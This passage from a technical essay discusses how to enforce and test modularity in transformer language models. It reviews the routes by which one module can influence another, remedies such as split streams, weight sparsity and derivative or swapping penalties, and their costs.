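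The comparison should use checkpoints with the same task loss, not the same number of training steps. A penalized network usually learns more slowly, and traffic can change as a model improves, as the corrections between layers did in OLMo. Soligo and colleagues similarly compared versions of their penalty by the modularity each produced at a given level of performance. The researcher should also report results at equal numbers of steps, since a control with the same loss may have had much less training.

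Three invented results show what to look for. The numbers are effects on B, as in the swapping test.

| Network | Penalized route | Unpenalized routes | Unpenalized routes' share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Penalty, without rerouting | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Penalty, with rerouting | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% |

The unpenalized routes carry a larger share of the traffic in both penalized networks, because the penalty reduces traffic on the route it covers. The amount of traffic on the unpenalized routes increases only in the last row. A study that reported only shares would therefore appear to show rerouting almost every time, even when that amount had not increased.

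The evidence would be stronger if traffic on the unpenalized routes increased as λ rose and traffic on the penalized route fell, and if this pattern recurred in several sets of networks with different starting weights. The researcher should also block the unpenalized routes at the end and compare how much the task loss rises in each network. If it rises no more in the penalized network, the extra traffic may not matter for the task.

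The main experiments with modularity penalties on transformers did not include this test. Liu and colleagues did not measure traffic through their transformer's skip connections, and Rathi and colleagues did not measure communication between regions of TopoLM's grid. Golechha and colleagues came closest, because their penalized and control GPT-2 models started from the same trained network and learned from the same text. Repeating their experiment with saved checkpoints and a placebo would be a practical way to run the full test.

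## Removing or charging the remaining routes

A researcher who finds an open route can remove it from the architecture or extend the penalty to cover it. Removing the route closes it regardless of how training goes, but usually raises the task loss. If the researcher extends the penalty instead, the architecture stays the same, but the network may learn to satisfy the penalty without becoming modular.

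### Splitting the stream

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* replaces the residual stream with the sum of two streams:

x = xₜ + xₑ

The token stream xₜ starts as the token embeddings, and only attention layers add to it. The context stream xₑ starts at zero, and only MLPs add to it. Queries, keys and MLP inputs come from the sum, x = xₜ + xₑ, while attention values come from xₜ alone. Attention heads therefore can never move an MLP's output to another token as content, and that output can only influence which tokens the heads attend to.

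The design also divides the stream's coordinates into one block for each attention head, and these blocks are the natural candidates for modules. With six heads and 516 coordinates, each block has 86. The designer chooses how far each value, output and MLP matrix may mix the blocks. Dense mixing uses an unrestricted matrix. Independent mixing gives each block its own small matrix, so no content passes between blocks. Kronecker mixing lets one block add another block's content to its own, scaled by a single weight for each pair of heads. That takes 36 weights, compared with about 266,000 for a dense matrix. The weights show how strongly each block feeds each other block, but each one still passes on all 86 of a block's numbers.

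| Mixing | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dense everywhere | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker in attention, dense in MLPs (recommended) | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent in attention, dense in MLPs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent everywhere | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The models have about 29 million parameters and were trained on school teaching materials. An increase of 0.20 in the loss means that the fully independent model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability. The dense model in the table already has two streams, so these figures don't include the effect of the split itself. In a separate comparison, the split raised the loss by about 3.5%, from 2.58 to 2.67.

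The order of the options is more believable than the percentages. The paper gives one value per setting, with no spread across training runs, and it reports losses of 2.48 and 2.84 for six-head models that seem to differ only in trivial ways. Independent mixing also removes five sixths of the weights in each matrix it applies to, so part of the 7.9% may come from the model being smaller. A fairer comparison would widen the blocks until both models had the same number of weights.

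The evidence on interpretability is suggestive. With independent attention, one head in layer 4 attended most strongly to the right noun in 48.3% of cases where the model had to work out what a pronoun referred to. In the dense model, several heads each did so in 25–30% of cases. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that the streams have separate functions, but the token stream contains the words themselves, and any language model would do worse without them. None of these tests measures how changing one block affects another.

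The recommended setting does little to close the routes between modules, because its dense MLPs can read from any block and write to any other. The fully independent setting closes much more. It normalizes each block separately, so the blocks no longer share a scale, and the attention pattern is the only route left between them before the output layer. Restricting each head's queries and keys to its own block would close that route too, but the model would then be six narrow transformers that share an output layer.

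*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, keeps the streams apart for longer, combining them only at the output.

### Sending everything through a sheet

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the direct link between layers. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that handles text, images and sound, and inserted a trained square matrix W after each transformer layer:

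u = Wh

h′ = W⁺u

Here h is the residual stream after the layer, and u is the activity of a sheet with as many units as the stream has coordinates. W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W, returns the shortest stream vector that would produce the same activity on the sheet. The next layer receives only h′. Unlike TopoLM's grids, this sheet holds the whole stream, so changing u changes everything the later layers receive.

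The detour blocks information only if W loses rank. If W has full rank, u determines h exactly. The matrices start as the identity plus noise of size 0.001, so at first the stream passes through almost unchanged.

If the rank is lower, it limits how many independent numbers get through, but it doesn't limit which module they come from. Take the two-coordinate stream and suppose that W gives both sheet units the sum of the coordinates, which makes its rank 1:

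stream (3, 0) → sheet (3, 3) → stream (1.5, 1.5)

Half of A's number is now in B's coordinate. The bottleneck has created a route that the bare skip connection didn't have.

The sheets are useful for another reason. Written in terms of sheet units, the step from one layer to the next is

u₂ = W₂W₁⁺u₁ + W₂f

where f is what the second layer adds. The matrix W₂W₁⁺ describes what the skip connection alone carries between the two sheets. In an ordinary residual network it would be the identity, with nothing to train. Here it has trained entries, so a modularity penalty could charge the ones that join different modules. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't do this, and used a spatial loss like TopoLM's.

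The spatial loss did not measurably reduce accuracy. The model answered 43.78% of questions correctly on OmniBench, which combines images, sound and text, against 43.70% for the same model fine-tuned without the loss. This is less surprising because the sheets can return the stream intact, and the training data were only 4,364 videos with captions from the original model.

To test what the clusters do, the researchers computed the difference between each unit's average activity for faces and for everything else. Adding this difference to 15% of the face-selective units made the model classify nearly every stimulus as a face. Subtracting it from the top 10% reduced face identification to nearly zero but had little effect on the identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification mostly intact.

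These effects are selective, which a smooth map alone would not guarantee. But subtracting the face pattern gives the later layers a signal that no face is present, which should hurt face recognition wherever the units got their information. This differs from removing a module. The main experiments also have no ordinary model for comparison, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can make similar interventions in models without a spatial layout.

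### Limiting every read and write

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which nearly all weights are zero, come closest to constraining every parameter. The limit applies to the embedding and output matrices, the biases, and every attention and MLP matrix, so a network can't avoid it by moving computation from one matrix to another. The one exception is a dense table that adjusts the output scores using only the current token, so it can't carry information between modules.

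Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and in the queries, keys and values. They do not directly limit the stream itself.

The attention pattern remains available as a route, and one of the sparse models uses it to decide whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over the text and writes the result, which is roughly the nesting depth, into one coordinate. A head in layer 4 uses that coordinate as a query, so the depth determines where it attends. Sparsity doesn't prevent this, but it makes the route easy to see because so few weights feed the query. This explanation correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists with too few brackets.

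Sparse connections do not necessarily form modules, though. The six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. A simpler circuit that closes quotation marks uses 9 of its components' 41 connections. A researcher who wants separate modules would have to add a rule about which of the few remaining weights may connect one module to another.

Individual weights seem easier to understand in these models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set MLP weights to zero one at a time, had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed, and checked the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and for 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Someone auditing the weights between two modules could use the same method.

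The evidence from small circuits is weaker. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer weight-sparse models and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which sentences about girls had to end in "when" and sentences about boys in "is". The circuit for the sensible version, ending in "she" or "he", had about 10.

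Normalization explains part of this. It amplifies whatever remains after pruning, so a signal that was too weak in the full model becomes strong enough. When Drori held the normalization scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger, though some still failed to match the full model's behaviour. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) uses a milder correction that would also suit ablation tests of modules. Each normalization layer divides by the larger of its own scale and the full model's scale on the same input, so it can't amplify what remains.

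Zhang's main result is a reason not to rely on pruning after training, the easier way to make a network sparse. Pruning a trained vision transformer made its weights more modular. The gap between its n-cut and that of shuffled copies rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. But the circuits for recognizing particular classes, which took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model, grew by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points and overlapped as much as before. Sparse training may still do better, since it limits the weights while the network is learning what to compute.

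Most attention links between tokens can be removed after training with little increase in loss. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that GPT-2 needed only 0.22% of its attention links, with a loss of 3.50 instead of 3.48. OLMo, another language model, needed 0.44%, with a loss of 2.29 instead of 2.25. This limits how many tokens a head draws on, but module A can still determine the one token from which B receives its values.

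The obstacle to weight sparsity is still the computation needed to train models from scratch. Barez and colleagues also say it is hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Charging influence instead of weights

All these methods restrict particular connections. A penalty could instead use derivatives to measure how much B's activations change when A's do, whatever the route.

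In the two-coordinate network, A's neuron in layer 1 writes into B's coordinate with weight w, and B's neuron in layer 2 reads it with weight 1. Suppose an attention head in layer 1 also copies A's coordinate into B's with strength v. If the network has no normalization and all the numbers are positive, B's neuron in layer 2 computes

b = s₂ + v s₁ + w s₁

where s₁ and s₂ are the starting values of A's and B's coordinates. The derivative of b with respect to s₁ is v + w, and the penalty is

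λ × average of (v + w)²

With a penalty on w², a network could reduce the penalty to zero by setting w to 0 and v to 1, and still pass all of A's number to B. But the derivative penalty is λ both before and after that change. If v is 1 and w is −1, the derivative penalty is zero, which is right for positive inputs because the two routes cancel.

The derivative also captures the route through normalization, which has no weight to penalize. When the next layer divides the stream (a, b) by its root mean square r, the derivative of B's normalized coordinate with respect to a is −ab/(2r³), which is −0.5 at (1, 1). The derivative misses only one route in the earlier table, the one through generated text, because choosing a token is a discontinuous step with no useful derivative.

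In a transformer, the penalty can apply at each layer to the derivatives of B's coordinates after the layer with respect to A's coordinates before it, across all tokens. The skip connection links each coordinate only to itself, so it adds nothing to these derivatives if the modules keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. If the derivatives were zero in every layer for every input, A could not affect B.

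### The cost of computing it

Let J be the table of derivatives, with a row for each of B's coordinates and a column for each of A's. Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per row. For GPT-2 Small, with half the stream in B and 1,024 tokens, that is about 393,000 passes. A random estimate needs only one. Draw a vector z whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and use a backward pass to compute Jᵀz. Then

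average of ‖Jᵀz‖² = sum of all squared entries of J

so a single draw is noisy but right on average. Training must then differentiate through this backward pass, which by a rough count makes each training step about three times as expensive.

Penalizing derivatives has a long history outside modularity. *DREG* (2026) traces it to contractive autoencoders, which use it to get stable representations, and to double backpropagation, which applies it across a whole network but takes considerable computation. *DREG*'s own version takes less because it multiplies the size of each neuron's incoming weights by the slope of the neuron's activation function, layer by layer. A version restricted to cross-module weights would be easy to add to an MLP penalty, but it would again leave out attention and normalization.

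The closest work on language models is *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* by Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025). They train two sparse autoencoders, which re-describe the input and output of an MLP as long lists of features with only k active at a time, and penalize the derivatives between the two lists. At most k² derivatives can be nonzero, so the computation stays manageable. This method changes the description of the MLP and leaves out the skip connection around it. Gao compares the two approaches in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* and argues that weight sparsity offers more certainty, because a missing weight definitely carries nothing. There seems to be no published transformer trained with a derivative penalty between modules.

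### Small derivatives, large effects

A derivative describes tiny changes around the inputs in the training data. Large changes can behave quite differently, and the attention pattern is the worst case. In the earlier example, A's coordinate a determined how a head divided its attention between two tokens with B values of 1 and 5:

| a | B receives | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 | about −0.0004 |
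| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| −5 | about 5 | about −0.0004 |

If a is always 5 or −5 in the training data, the penalty is almost zero even though A fully controls what B receives. The penalty could itself cause training to reach this state, by turning a gradual influence into a switch.

Normalization has a milder form of the problem. At (7, 1) the derivative is only −0.028, although raising a from 1 to 7 cuts B's input from 1 to 0.2. Gao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this matters in practice. Their circuits were far larger when they chose nodes by their derivatives than when they learned which nodes to keep, so derivatives were a poor guide to which nodes the model could do without.

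Rescaling a coordinate and the weights applied to it can also lower this penalty. Multiplying each derivative by the typical spread of A's coordinate and dividing by the typical spread of B's prevents this.

To measure the effects of larger changes in A, a penalty has to make those changes. One way is to add noise to A's activations and penalize the squared change in B. For small noise, this penalty equals the noise variance times the squared derivative, and for larger noise it begins to detect switches. Qian and colleagues found that training with noise could be slow and hurt performance, so they derived a formula to replace it.

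The swapping test can also serve as a penalty. During training, the researcher would replace A's activations for each input in a batch with those from another input, and add the squared change in B to the loss. In the example above, swapping 5 for −5 changes what B receives by 4, so the penalty is 16, while the derivative penalty is almost zero. This takes one extra run of the network and one extra backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Passing the swapping test would no longer prove much, since the network was trained to pass it. The researcher would need to hold out some kinds of text for the final swaps, or rely on a decoder.

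### What separation costs

Closing every route can worsen a model's fit to its data, because modules that can't share a stream must each learn any knowledge they both need. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda built around gradient routing, gives the example of virology and general biology, which both depend on genetics. It warns that the most useful kinds of structure may be "prohibitively costly" to a model's fit. The losses of the dual-stream models also suggest that imposing structure worsens fit, as do Gao and colleagues' results, where making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss.

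Size can buy back some of this. Gao and colleagues found that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured a similar exchange for activations. They trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the width of the MLPs and the number K of MLP neurons that could be active at once, and fitted

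loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP neurons per stream coordinate. Cutting K from 64 to 8 takes an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The neurons also became easier to explain. Short descriptions predicted when they would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% in an ordinary model with the same loss, where guessing gives 50%. These models leave attention unrestricted and have no modules, so the formula says little about the price of separating A from B. It does suggest that the price of structure isn't fixed.

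Oskin (2026) reports a more optimistic result in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*. A pressure against correlation between units made circuits more independent and reduced the reuse of their parts "at no quality cost". The tests on running networks show that lower correlation isn't the same as independence, but Oskin's result is evidence against the view that less sharing always lowers quality.

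A better reply to the objection is that modules can share some information without sharing everything. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen divide the residual stream into named variables, each with its own coordinates. Each attention head or MLP reads a fixed set of variables and writes one new variable to coordinates that no other component writes to. The skip connections still carry every variable to later layers, but they no longer hide which components use which variables, because each use is an explicit read.

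Training such a model takes care because gradient descent can't make discrete choices directly. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes how a head starts with a mixture of candidate variables and later settles on one, after which software can translate the model into Python. *Weights to Code* (2026) makes every variable a single number and appends new variables to the stream instead of adding them to existing ones. All this work aims at models whose whole computation can be written as a program. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* describes the extension of such structure to ordinary language modelling as an open question.

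A penalized transformer could use a looser version. The designer reserves a few coordinates that A may write and B may read, and penalizes every other route. When computing a derivative or swapping penalty, the designer holds those coordinates at their original values so that permitted communication is not penalized.

The channel also needs a limit on how much it carries, since a single precise number can encode a great deal. Adding random noise to each shared coordinate provides one. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a coordinate can then carry at most

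½ × log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits per token, which is 2 bits if the signal has 15 times the variance of the noise. The limit fails if the network can make the signal larger, so the designer has to fix its variance. It also fails if each layer receives fresh noise, because B could read the coordinate in several layers and average the noise away. The noise should therefore enter once, when A writes.

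Nobody seems to have measured how many such coordinates a language model would need. One could train the same model with 0, 2, 8 and 32 of them and compare each loss with that of an unrestricted model of equal size. This would show whether a few declared channels are enough. If the loss stayed high even with 32, the objection would look much stronger.

### Matching routes to remedies and tests

For a small model trained from scratch, the safest combination is to assign each coordinate and head to a single module, normalize each module separately, and declare a channel for anything the modules must share. For a large existing model, a swapping penalty is more realistic because it doesn't require rebuilding the architecture.

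The tests below check one route at a time. Each compares two runs of the trained network and holds everything outside the route at its values from the first run. A final test should swap all of A's activations, to catch routes missing from the list.

| Route from A to B | Remedy | Test that it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| B's neurons read A's coordinates | Forbid or charge cross-module read weights | Swap A's coordinates only where B's neurons read them. The neurons should not change. |
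| A's neurons write into B's coordinates | Forbid or charge cross-module writes, or write-read products | Swap A's neurons within one layer. That layer's additions to B's coordinates should not change. |
| Attention values | Give each head one owner, or use independent mixing | Swap A's coordinates where heads read values, with attention patterns fixed. B's coordinates should not change. |
| Attention pattern | Restrict queries and keys to the owner's coordinates, or use a swapping penalty | Swap A's coordinates where B's heads compute queries and keys. The patterns should not change. |
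| Normalization | Normalize each module separately | Double A's coordinates. B's normalized inputs should not change. |
| Skip connection between different owners | Keep one owner per coordinate, or charge the skip matrix between sheets | Switch off the layers in between and swap A. B should not change. |
| Generated text | Leave it open in training | Supply the same fixed text with and without A. B should not change. |
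| Declared channel | Limit its coordinates and add noise | Hold the channel fixed and swap the rest of A. B should not change. |
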